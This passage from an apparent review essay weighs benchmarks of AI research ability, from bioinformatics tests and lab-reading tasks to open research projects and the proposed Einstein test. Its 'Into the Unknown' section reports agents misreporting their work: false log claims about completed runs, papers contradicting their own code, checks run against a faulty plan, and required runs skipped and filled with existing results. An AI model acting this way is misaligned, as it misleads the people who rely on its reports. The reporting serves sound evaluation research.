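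A better scoring method would give credit for reporting that the data conflict with the expected answer, whichever option the agent chose. Model judges might help if they have the right instructions. Zhang and Li tested a judge based on Opus 5.5. With ordinary instructions and the original answer key, in just 12% of cases it scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that didn't. After they told it that matching the key wasn't enough, the figure rose to 83%.

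Recall is less of a problem on GeneBench-Pro because its data are synthetic. On the four problems in the audit, the Claude models' answers changed correctly with the reversed data in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). In one problem, Opus 5.5 had to compare how strongly two stretches of DNA interact in patients and in a control group. It estimated the difference as 1.87, and as −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it failed both times, even though its estimate reversed exactly with the data. A model with a low score on GeneBench-Pro may therefore still have some skill with data, whereas high scores on BAISBench can exaggerate that skill.

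### Comparing agents with human solvers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* introduced BioMysteryBench, which adds human attempts. The benchmark uses real biological data with labels removed, such as where a sample came from, and the agent has to recover this information by analysing the data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic objected to earlier benchmarks that treat one scientist's conclusions as the answer key, because those conclusions depend on subjective choices of method. A sample's origin is a fact that doesn't depend on those choices.

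Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, says that up to five specialists attempted each problem. The designers labelled a problem "human-solvable" if at least one specialist solved it and "human-difficult" if none did. These labels are better than an estimate of how long the work would take, but they describe what a group can do. Suppose each specialist has an independent 30% chance of solving any given problem. At least one of five will solve it about 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. A model that solved 60% of the problems would then be twice as successful as any individual specialist, but would solve far fewer than the 83% labelled human-solvable.

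The "human-difficult" label is also uncertain. In the same example, all five specialists would fail on 17% of problems by bad luck, and if only two had tried, both would fail on 49%. A model that solved some of these problems wouldn't necessarily have done anything an ordinary specialist couldn't do. Vals AI counts refusals by biology safety filters as failures, which could make a model with strict filters look less capable than it is.

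Removing labels makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out, because a model might recognise a public dataset from its contents. Researchers could check for this as Zhang and Li did, by altering the data so that it points to a different origin.

### Reading everyday laboratory results

Scientists have to read gels, plates and instruments before they have a table of numbers to analyse. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test this skill with 100 routine tasks. OpenAI argues that benchmarks based on published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, because scientists choose which images to publish.

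DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available credit and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. In one task, Astra had to choose a bacterial colony using a gel, on which DNA fragments of different lengths form separate bands. It told two band patterns apart but mixed up which experimental result each represented, and chose the wrong colony. In another, it overcounted the colonies on a plate by about 12%, missing some and counting empty spots as colonies.

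The number of colonies on a new plate can't be in a model's training data, so these tasks test fairly directly whether the model can read evidence. Laboratory technicians also use these skills every day, so mistakes like Astra's are evidence against a claim of Nobel-level ability for any system meant to run experiments alone.

DeepTech also describes an experiment in which models had to respond to evidence that changed partway through. For a benchmark called AI Scientists' Last Exam, researchers connected seven models to automated laboratories, where the models proposed chemical mixtures and received real measurements. In some runs, the researchers secretly introduced an error into the liquid-dispensing equipment. The models got back to their target in 12 of the 20 affected runs.

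In one of these runs, Claude repeated an old mixture, got a clearly different result and correctly inferred that something had changed. But it had difficulty deciding which of its earlier results it could still use. It kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi saw a similar inconsistency, dismissed it as noise and never recovered. Neither model could have remembered the right mixture, so prior knowledge of the answer can't explain these mistakes.

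## Carrying out open research projects: Into the Unknown

The benchmarks discussed so far test parts of research, such as one calculation, forecast or analysis. Anthropic's definition describes a system that works alone for days or weeks, so a more direct test is to give an agent a whole project. *Into the Unknown* does this with questions that nobody has answered. A team from Carnegie Mellon University, several US national laboratories and other institutions published it in October 2026.

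### Grading research without an answer key

If an agent repeats a published study, an evaluator can compare its result with the original, but new research has no earlier result to compare against. Expert reviewers are slow and often disagree, and model judges are poor at recognising novelty. *Into the Unknown* therefore narrowed each project until a scientist could state in advance what a successful paper would have to do.

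Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, chose 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up that they believed was unpublished and worth publishing if done well. Every project needs only a computer. Some require a method that beats an existing one. About half are more exploratory, and the agent must decide which experiment would answer a question such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

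The scientists also listed what they would require of a paper. Claude Opus 5 turned their lists into detailed instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected in 112 edits. The conditions fall into three groups:

- *Integrity*: the paper doesn't claim work that the agent never did, and its numbers match the logs.
- *Completeness*: the agent has handed in all the required files and records.
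- *Sufficiency*: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A paper is valid only if it meets every condition in all three groups. The agents receive the conditions before they start, so unlike solvers of some FrontierScience problems, they don't have to guess what the scientist wanted.

### One project from direction to paper

Scientists who study materials with X-rays have limited time on expensive machines, so they want to learn as much as possible from each measurement. In 2019, Marcus Noack of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and his colleagues described a program that chooses the measurements itself. It estimates the whole pattern from the points measured so far, finds where the estimate is least certain, and uses a rule to pick the next point. The follow-up project is to invent a rule that lets the program reconstruct five artificial test patterns faster than it can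 with two existing rules, SMART and gSMART.

The first draft of the rubric required improvement on a "vast majority" of the five patterns. In the edited version, the top result requires the new rule to match the final accuracy of both older rules on at least four of the five patterns, using no more than half the measurements on each. The edits also forbade tuning the rule by hand for each pattern and corrected Opus 5's mistake about a software package, which did not already contain SMART and gSMART.

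Claude Opus 4.8 tried several rules and wrote a 14-page paper about the best one. On one pattern, its own comparison program labelled the result a "regression", meaning the new rule did worse than the old ones. Claude replied that it had lost only to gSMART and an evenly spaced grid, not to SMART, and called this "an honest non-win". It acknowledged that it had not doubled the speed on even two patterns, but stopped there and described its submission as complete.

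The instructions also required ten runs of every method. The agent ran the grid only once per pattern, which was sensible because a grid picks the same points every time. But it then falsely wrote in its log that all the methods, including the grid, had ten runs. All 15 of Opus 4.8's submissions, including this one, failed the integrity check.

### What the nine agents produced

Nine agents attempted all 15 projects. They had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete.

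| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Project-specific conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
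| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both the integrity and completeness checks, but it did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

A total of 114 papers failed the integrity check, many for more than one reason. Of these, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not finished. Outright fabrication seems to have been rarer, since only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

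The researchers describe the 114 papers as "not honest", which is too strong if it implies an intention to deceive. A table would also contradict the evidence if the agent had failed to update it after its last run. Either way, the paper would mislead a reader who relied on it.

Strict marking doesn't explain most of these failures. If a paper could pass by meeting 90% of the integrity conditions, 104 of the 135 papers would still fail, including every paper by the six lower-scoring agents. The three leading agents did much better, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes suggest that false reporting is avoidable in AI-written papers.

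### How much the zero depends on the marking

All-or-nothing grading is much harsher on the project-specific conditions. Suppose a project has 40 conditions and an agent meets each one independently 83.6% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did on average. Its chance of a perfect paper would be 0.836⁴⁰, or about 0.08%. If the agent improved to 98% per condition, that chance would rise to 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

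In practice, the conditions aren't independent. An agent that keeps poor logs may fail several at once, and when failures cluster in some papers, more of the others are perfect than the formula predicts. The integrity results suggest how large this effect could be. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions and passed all of them on 73% of its papers, which is what we would expect from about 14 independent conditions. If the project-specific conditions also behaved like 14 independent ones, the agent would write a perfect paper about one time in twelve, and could easily produce none in 15 attempts. The absence of perfect papers therefore adds little to the 83.6% figure.

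A strict rule is still reasonable for some conditions, because one invented result can make a whole paper worthless, but it is harder to defend for paperwork. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files or had inadequate records. Such records, including a dated plan written before the experiments and a log of failed attempts, help others check the work, and the agents knew they had to supply them. But a good scientist might forget one too, and few people would conclude that she couldn't do research.

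The judge found that 83 papers missed the scientist's scientific targets, while the other 52 failed for other reasons. Some of those reasons went beyond clerical errors, since 120 papers broke requirements about methods and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations. Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers met at least 90% of the success conditions.

*Into the Unknown* gives no score for a human team, which matters more than usual because nobody had done the projects before. The scientists expected good work on them to be publishable, but they couldn't know that every target was achievable. Perhaps no rule can halve the number of measurements on four of the five X-ray patterns. Then an agent that did excellent work and reported it truthfully would still miss the top result. If one of Noack's colleagues had spent a month on the project under the same rubric, their score would help show whether Opus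 4.8 gave up too early or the target was too high.

### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, including its own 15. A paper counted as meeting a condition only if it did so in at least three of the four gradings. The researchers chose this judge because its grades were consistent. In a test on 52 papers, it gave the same overall grade all four times for 87% of them, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5. This consistency doesn't show that its grades were correct or that it graded its own papers fairly.

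To check the judge's accuracy, the researchers showed scientists three follow-ups to their own papers, without saying which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had met the proposed direction. This is encouraging, but if nearly all of those judgements were negative, a judge that failed every paper would have done almost as well. Agreement fell to about 80% on major weaknesses and 69% on scientific quality and impact.

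Even the 69% somewhat overstates agreement, because it gives each paper equal weight and leaves out comments that the rubrics didn't cover. The scientists made 73 comments about quality and impact. The rubrics covered 55 of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 35, or 48% of the total. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had seen the same summaries but rated the paper's engagement with the literature as substantive. Quality and impact distinguish a laureate's work from a merely competent paper, so the judge is least reliable on the criteria that would matter most to a claim of Nobel-level ability.

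The papers in this check came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra scored its own papers fairly. Mild favouritism could explain GPT-6 Astra's 3.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on project-specific conditions. The finding that no paper met every condition is more reliable, because favouritism would have made a perfect score more likely.

### Three recurring faults

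The researchers also inspected the full records of 64 runs for three faults they had chosen beforehand. Claude Opus 5 searched for examples, and three of the researchers checked its findings.

*Lenient self-verification*, or accepting weak checks as proof that the work is finished, appeared in 58 runs. In the quantum algorithm project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two resolutions but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments against the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 experimental runs were complete, and the agent relied on that result in its later reviews.

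*Insufficient backtracking* appeared in 34 runs. An agent with this fault notices that it has missed a goal and writes about the shortfall instead of trying another approach. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new way to represent the surroundings of atoms in tantalum, a metal. After much work, it found that the method still needed too much training data and did worse than the existing method on all three other metals it tried. The agent then wrote the paper around these results.

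*Self-directed scope reduction* appeared in 21 runs. In another quantum computing project, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped two compute-heavy runs and filled in their results with ones it already had, arguing that the results must be equal. A scientist might make the same argument to a colleague, but the instructions required the runs.

The second fault is the most relevant to research judgement. It is also the hardest to identify, because the right decision depends on whether another approach would have worked, and nobody knows that for these projects. The first fault is easier to recognise, because a checker that never consults the original plan is a mistake whatever the scientific result.

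The 64 runs came from seven of the nine agents. The other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had the highest scores, so these faults may be less common in the best current systems. Lenient checking appeared in six of the 12 inspected runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and in every inspected run by the other six agents. Those six also had no papers that passed the integrity check, which fits the idea that poor checking leads to false reports.

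Running for longer didn't seem to raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished in about three hours, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost 20 and scored much lower. Among projects by the same agent, the researchers found no clear relation between running time and score. The 135 papers took about 14 hours each on average, though the agents could have continued for weeks.

### Scientists grading attempts at their own questions

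A more direct way to grade open research is to ask people who have just answered the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent received each paper's central question without the answer, and at least one of the paper's authors reviewed what the agent wrote.

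One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for graphics processors. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

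The agent did the engineering with almost no help. It repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers thought its first ideas resembled their own early approaches. So the failure came later, as it did with the AI-generated ideas that lost their lead once people carried them out.

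In the data project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. Although it had 110 hours left, it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

Model reviewers that the agent consulted found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. In both projects, it left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. This is better evidence of poor judgement than the backtracking failures in *Into the Unknown*, because a specialist who had worked on the question for months could see that the agent's evidence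 didn't support its decision.

GPT-5.6 Sol made different mistakes with its budget when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the data question. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose properly. It found a dataset with real changes, which Opus 4.8 had hardly used, but it made no new contribution either.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The human authors had months and far more computing power than the AI system. A second human team with six days and the same budget as the system might also have failed.

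The two studies seem to conflict on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the agent's code and records and found no significant attempt to make its results look better than they were. The same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 projects in *Into the Unknown*. Much of the difference is probably because Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a paper more convincing, while the integrity check also covers careless mismatches between a paper and its code. Instructions may matter too. In the NeurIPS projects, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five because it was told to check their work. Both studies are consistent with an agent that readily admits disappointing results but makes many false statements about what it did.

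### Partial credit against a hidden paper

All-or-nothing marking only partly explains the low scores in open research. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives partial credit on 40 tasks in ten fields. Each task comes from a published paper. The organisers withhold that paper from the agent but provide the question, the raw data and some related papers. Each part of the agent's work earns points under a rubric based on the withheld paper. A score of 50 means the work is as good as the paper, and a higher score means it is better.

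The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Even taking the best result on each task from 17 models in a simpler set-up gives an average of only 26.5. The most common problems were using the wrong experimental procedure, presenting evidence that didn't match what the task required, and leaving out the central scientific result. The benchmark dates from June 2026 and its best-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.7, so newer systems may do better.

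*ResearchClawBench* avoids one weakness of *Into the Unknown*, because a human team has already shown that each task is achievable. But unlike the questions in *Into the Unknown*, its questions have already been answered. The models could have seen the published papers in training, and those in the simpler set-up could search the web. Contamination would tend to raise their scores, so it can't explain why they were so low. The low scores might be partly due to rubrics tied to one paper's approach, as with FrontierScience.

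## Rediscovering known breakthroughs: the Einstein test

The Einstein test gives an AI system only what people knew before a breakthrough and checks whether it reaches the same theory. It attempts to test whether a system is "Nobel-level" in the sense of making discoveries, without waiting decades for a prize committee to recognize them. Unlike the goal of an open research project, a past breakthrough is known to be achievable, and nobody now disputes its importance.

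### The rules of the test

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed the test as a way to identify AI that might come to exceed human intelligence in every domain. A suitable breakthrough must have introduced concepts that were essentially absent from human knowledge and that went on to have large effects. It can be the work of many people over many years, as quantum mechanics was. They exclude discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search, such as the periodic table. The periodic table is an odd example, because Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted the properties of the missing elements. They begin with physics and mathematics because experts in those fields can check whether two differently expressed theories are formally equivalent.

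The test has six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks the procedure for bias.
2. The committee reveals the breakthrough. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The committee supplies a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing later.
4. The system trains on this dataset, while the committee checks that nobody steers it towards the solution.
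5. The system receives the questions that prompted the original work.
6. A separate team answers its requests for experimental results.

The attempt ends when the system announces a solution, whether right or wrong, or gives up. To keep hints out of the prompt, historians of science must find the questions the original scientists asked before they knew what they would discover. The prompt must also not imply that an answer exists, because a researcher has to be able to conclude that a problem is not worth pursuing. Few other tests cover this part of research judgement.

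The system may request any experiment that was possible at the time. If the necessary apparatus did not exist, the system has to invent it. The team may refuse an experiment that would cost far more than those behind the original discovery, but a refusal could itself be a hint, because the system can infer that a cheaper route exists. The system may also request an experiment that nobody has ever run. Under a May 2026 revision of the proposal, the team must then have it carried out, which could make a single attempt last months.

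### What Einstein had already published by 1911

Demis Hassabis proposed a version of the test at an AI congress in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), a system would learn everything people knew up to 1911 and then try to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis predicts that a system will pass within the next decade.

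The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the training cutoff date. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907, as Tom Zahavy recounts in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person in free fall feels no gravity. It led him to the *equivalence principle*, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in any small region. Einstein had published this idea by 1911, so it would be in the training data of a system trained on everything up to that date.

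The system would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, as Einstein did in 1912, and then find the right equations. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close in 1913, but abandoned the right approach because they wrongly concluded that it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity. By 1915, David Hilbert was racing Einstein to find the equations, so at least one other person was capable of the last stage. A 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder.

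An evaluator could check whether a system had gone beyond the physics of 1911 by asking how much the Sun bends passing starlight. Einstein's 1911 theory gave about half the value of general relativity. A more obvious check, the orbit of Mercury, would be less reliable. Astronomers had tried to explain an unexpected shift in that orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, and a system could match the observed shift by giving Vulcan a suitable mass.

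With either date, passing the test would mean matching one of the greatest discoveries in physics, a standard well above that of most Nobel Prizes. A system that failed might still equal a typical laureate. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that passing would show superintelligence rather than human-level intelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among people. Einstein's Nobel Prize was mainly for explaining how light ejects electrons from metal, and the citation did not mention relativity.

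### Modern models and models trained on old text

Current frontier models can't take the test as designed, because their training data includes general relativity. If one of them derived the theory, it might be recalling a textbook, an extreme case of contamination. Telling the model to pretend that it is 1911 wouldn't remove the knowledge. Developers could train a new model on modern text without any mention of relativity, but writing about black holes, particle accelerators and satellite navigation would still contain many of the theory's consequences.

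The alternative is to train a model only on old text. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) as a recent attempt at a historical test. Hla used text from before 1900. His cutoff is far more demanding than Hassabis's, because a model would have to discover special relativity as well as general relativity.

Another model of this kind is Talkie, by Alec Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud. AI Beat's *The Model That Stopped at 1930* reports that it has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. Although this text predates digital computers, Talkie can write basic Python programs when its prompt includes examples. This shows that a model trained on old text can learn an unfamiliar system of rules, although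 following examples is much easier than inventing a theory.

Relativity appeared before Talkie's cutoff, but a committee could test the model on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission. The restriction to English might be a serious handicap, since physicists published much of the relevant work in German. Talkie's training text is also small. Large language models learn from trillions of words, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

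A failure by such a model would therefore be weak evidence about frontier systems. Suppose a small model trained on old text would pass 2% of the time if language models in general had the required ability, and never if they lacked it. A failure would then lower the odds that they have it by only 2%. A success would be very strong evidence, provided no later knowledge had leaked into the training data. Leaks could come from a modern preface to an old book, or from examples written by modern models to teach the system to follow instructions.

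Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that a system might fail with historical data and still make breakthroughs with today's, but they argue that people develop expertise from far less text than AI systems use, so the ability should come mainly from how a system learns. This is reasonable for a future system that learns as efficiently as a person. Current language models, however, need vast amounts of text to become competent at all, so a shortage of old text remains a good explanation for their failures.

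### Which facts to put in the question

A test question could give away part of the discovery, even to a model that had never read about relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues, for example, suggest asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, without the insight of relativity. But before 1905, nobody had observed moving clocks running slow. Physicists already had an equation with a separate time for moving objects, which Henri Poincaré called "fictitious". Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time. Asking a system to explain time dilation gives away that step, because the question already presents the slowing as real.

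The same difficulty arises with real observations. In 1911, both Mercury and the Moon appeared to deviate from the paths predicted by Newton's laws. Astronomers later traced the Moon's deviation to irregularities in the Earth's rotation. An examiner who knows the outcome would mention Mercury and leave out the Moon, but a physicist at the time would have had to decide which discrepancy, if either, was a reason to doubt Newton.

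The choice of which facts to give a system could account for most of its apparent success. If a system finds the theory 30% of the time when given the right facts, but would pick out those facts by itself only 5% of the time, it would make the whole discovery in 1.5% of attempts.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving the system early observations plus "consistency constraints", which are conditions any acceptable theory must satisfy. For general relativity, this would give away even more. Much of Einstein's work before 1913 was deciding what to require of the theory, including that it agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and that the energy of a gravitational field itself produce gravity. A fairer test would give the system the whole scientific literature and a broad question, such as whether any accepted theories conflict. The system would then have to choose the problem itself, though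 attempts would take longer and be less likely to succeed.

### Hiding the names of famous discoveries

Another way to test a modern model is to disguise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment that suggests how much a model's success can depend on names. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model had to decide which of two rival explanations was a *reinterpretation*, a change in what an existing theory means. Einstein's relativity was a reinterpretation because it kept equations Hendrik Lorentz had used but removed the aether, an invisible substance thought to carry light waves.

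The model judged three historical episodes and two invented ones, each 12 times with the names shown and 12 times with every name replaced by a meaningless label. In a third condition, the researchers also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
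| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers on these five episodes, and they don't claim that this applies more widely. The quasicrystal result fits their conclusion well. The invented episodes fit it badly, because the model's score on them also fell sharply without the names, even though it couldn't have been remembering events that never happened. Meaningful names may have helped the model understand the explanations or pick out the one that sounded like a reinterpretation.

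The overall score of 48% also combines very different results across episodes. The model was right every time about relativity but only 17 times out of 48, or 35%, about the others. On the invented episodes, it chose the wrong explanation three-quarters of the time, so it seems to have relied on some misleading feature rather than guessed.

The model recognised relativity despite the disguise because the theory's algebra is famous. The factor 1/√(1 − v²), where *v* is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, looks the same whatever the quantities are called. A larger model would probably recognise more discoveries this way. Leaving the formula out of the question might not help, because the model could derive it while working and then remember the rest of the theory. The gene experiment was easier to disguise because, once the gene name was coded, there was no well-known equation to recognise.

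This task was also much easier than the Einstein test, because the model had to choose between two explanations that other people had written instead of producing its own.

### AInstein's research problems

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, began as a plan to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. The published study (Mishra and Sahu, 2025) instead gave models problems from 1,214 less famous papers, all accepted by ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The models proposed, criticised and revised solutions without access to outside sources.

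A model judge rated over 70% of the solutions as addressing the problem, but under 19% as strictly matching the approach in the paper, so at least 73% of the successful solutions used a different approach. Mishra and Sahu take this as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than remembering the papers. That is plausible, though a model could also recall some other standard method. A blind study with twenty experts supported the automatic scoring, but a solution that looks good on paper may still fail when tried, as happened with the AI research ideas in natural language processing.

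If most good solutions differ from the historical one, a test that requires the same method will reject many of them. Benrimoh and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting any theory that is formally equivalent to the original, but few fields outside physics and mathematics can define equivalence so precisely. Even in physics, a system might find a different theory that also fits everything known in 1915, and examiners would have to decide whether it was as good as the original.

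The models' failures are more relevant to Einstein's work. They struggled when a solution required an analogy from a different field, as general relativity did. Einstein had to use the mathematics of curved surfaces to describe gravity, and he needed Grossmann's help to learn it.

### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models could not pass the Einstein test because they lack one of three kinds of reasoning. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash uses *deduction* to predict that a patient with measles will get one. She uses *induction* when she sees the rash in hundreds of measles patients and infers the general rule. She uses *abduction* when she sees a rash and proposes measles as the explanation.

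Zahavy considers AI systems good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction. He thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not invent them. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* notes that he accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, where the possible causes are already known, as in the doctor's case. He thinks they can't do "manipulative abduction", in which a person imagines acting in a physical situation and arrives at an explanation for which no words yet exist.

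His argument has two main premises. The first is that an AI system improves by reducing the error between its predictions and the data. Newton's theory already fit the data almost perfectly, so reducing error would not have led such a system to replace it. The second is that Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining physical sensations, which a model trained on text can't have.

The first premise fits how models are trained better than it fits how they work afterwards. A trained model can examine a contradiction between two theories even if both fit the data. Zahavy himself says that an AI could notice that Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, conflict with Newton's idea of time. Shalyt and colleagues propose that a system revise its assumptions when it finds this kind of contradiction. So the lack of errors in Newton's predictions is a problem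 only for a system that looks only for prediction errors.

The second premise depends heavily on how Einstein described his own thinking. He said that words seemed to play no role in it, and he imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space. But one can reach the same comparison on paper. In a gravitational field, Newton's laws give

mᵢa = m_g g

where mᵢ is an object's resistance to acceleration, m_g is the mass that gravity acts on, *a* is the object's acceleration and *g* is the strength of the field. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion, so *a* = *g* for every object. If a box far from any planet accelerates upwards at *g*, the floor approaches every released object at *g* too. The two situations have the same equation of motion, and a system that compared equations could notice this without imagining how it feels to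 fall. Einstein's bolder step was to propose that light and everything else would also behave identically in the two situations. It is unclear why that step would require a body.

Particle physics has more examples against the second premise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reviews eight episodes in which physicists introduced new concepts into their theory of fundamental particles. In four of them, a mathematical requirement came before the decisive experiment. For example, physicists inferred that particles come in complete families because certain terms in the equations would not cancel otherwise. These cases support Zahavy's view that great theories can precede the data, but the physicists did not need to imagine a bodily sensation to develop their theories.

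Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI benchmark already tests the logical part of an abductive leap. In its visual puzzles, the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has verified scores of about 98% on the first version. Inferring a rule for coloured grids is far simpler than inventing a physical principle, but these scores make it hard to claim that models are incapable of abduction. Zahavy's case for a permanent limit is therefore weak, although no language model has yet proposed a theory comparable to relativity.

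Shalyt and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation for that absence. They argue that models can produce new ideas, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," but can't tell which are worth years of work. Leading physicists have a feel for which questions are both important and answerable, but they rarely write down how they choose, so models have little to learn from. This fits the NeurIPS projects, in which the agent's first ideas resembled those of the human researchers but it chose poorly which to pursue.

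They also sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and find no AI discovery of the third kind. A claim of Nobel-level ability may not require one. Robert Laughlin shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, and they class that theory as a new solution.

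### Artificial worlds with hidden laws

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another test, in which researchers invent a world with its own physical laws and ask a system to discover them. No textbook describes these laws, so a frontier model could take the test with all its modern training. The system could request any experiment and get the result from a simulation within seconds. Physicists could take the same test to provide a human baseline, which is impossible for relativity because physicists already know the theory.

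Researchers could also create as many artificial worlds as they needed, whereas history offers few breakthroughs as large as relativity. If a system solved half of 50 worlds, its score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If systems succeeded in artificial worlds but made no comparable discoveries in the real one, Shalyt and colleagues think the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated to find or impossible to test with available experiments.

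That conclusion would require artificial worlds as difficult as the real one. If a designer only changed the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, a system could succeed by fitting a curve. A test of the kind of step Einstein took would need a world with a law that familiar concepts express badly. That world should also include irrelevant facts and misleading anomalies, like the Moon's irregular motion. Designers are likely to borrow from physics they know, so a model might recognise a disguised version of a real theory, as it did with relativity.

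Marking would also need care, because a simple theory can be perfectly self-consistent and still describe nothing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested a "theory" that replaces every state of a system with zero. Zero always stays zero, so the theory's predictions exactly match its own later states, and it passed a standard check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second check, on whether the theory preserved information about chosen measurements, rejected it every time. A fair test in an artificial world should therefore require the AI to predict the results of experiments it has not seen.

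The same researchers ran a tiny version of such a world by hiding the term 0.4 sin 3*x* in simulated data. In each of three runs, a model made eight proposals for what was missing, and an automatic filter accepted two to five of them. The filter did reject every proposal when the data contained only noise. But the model never proposed sin 3*x*, though it suggested related terms such as sin 3.7*x*. An evaluator who counted accepted proposals would therefore have credited it with finding a law it had missed.

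## Claims of new discoveries in mathematics and biology

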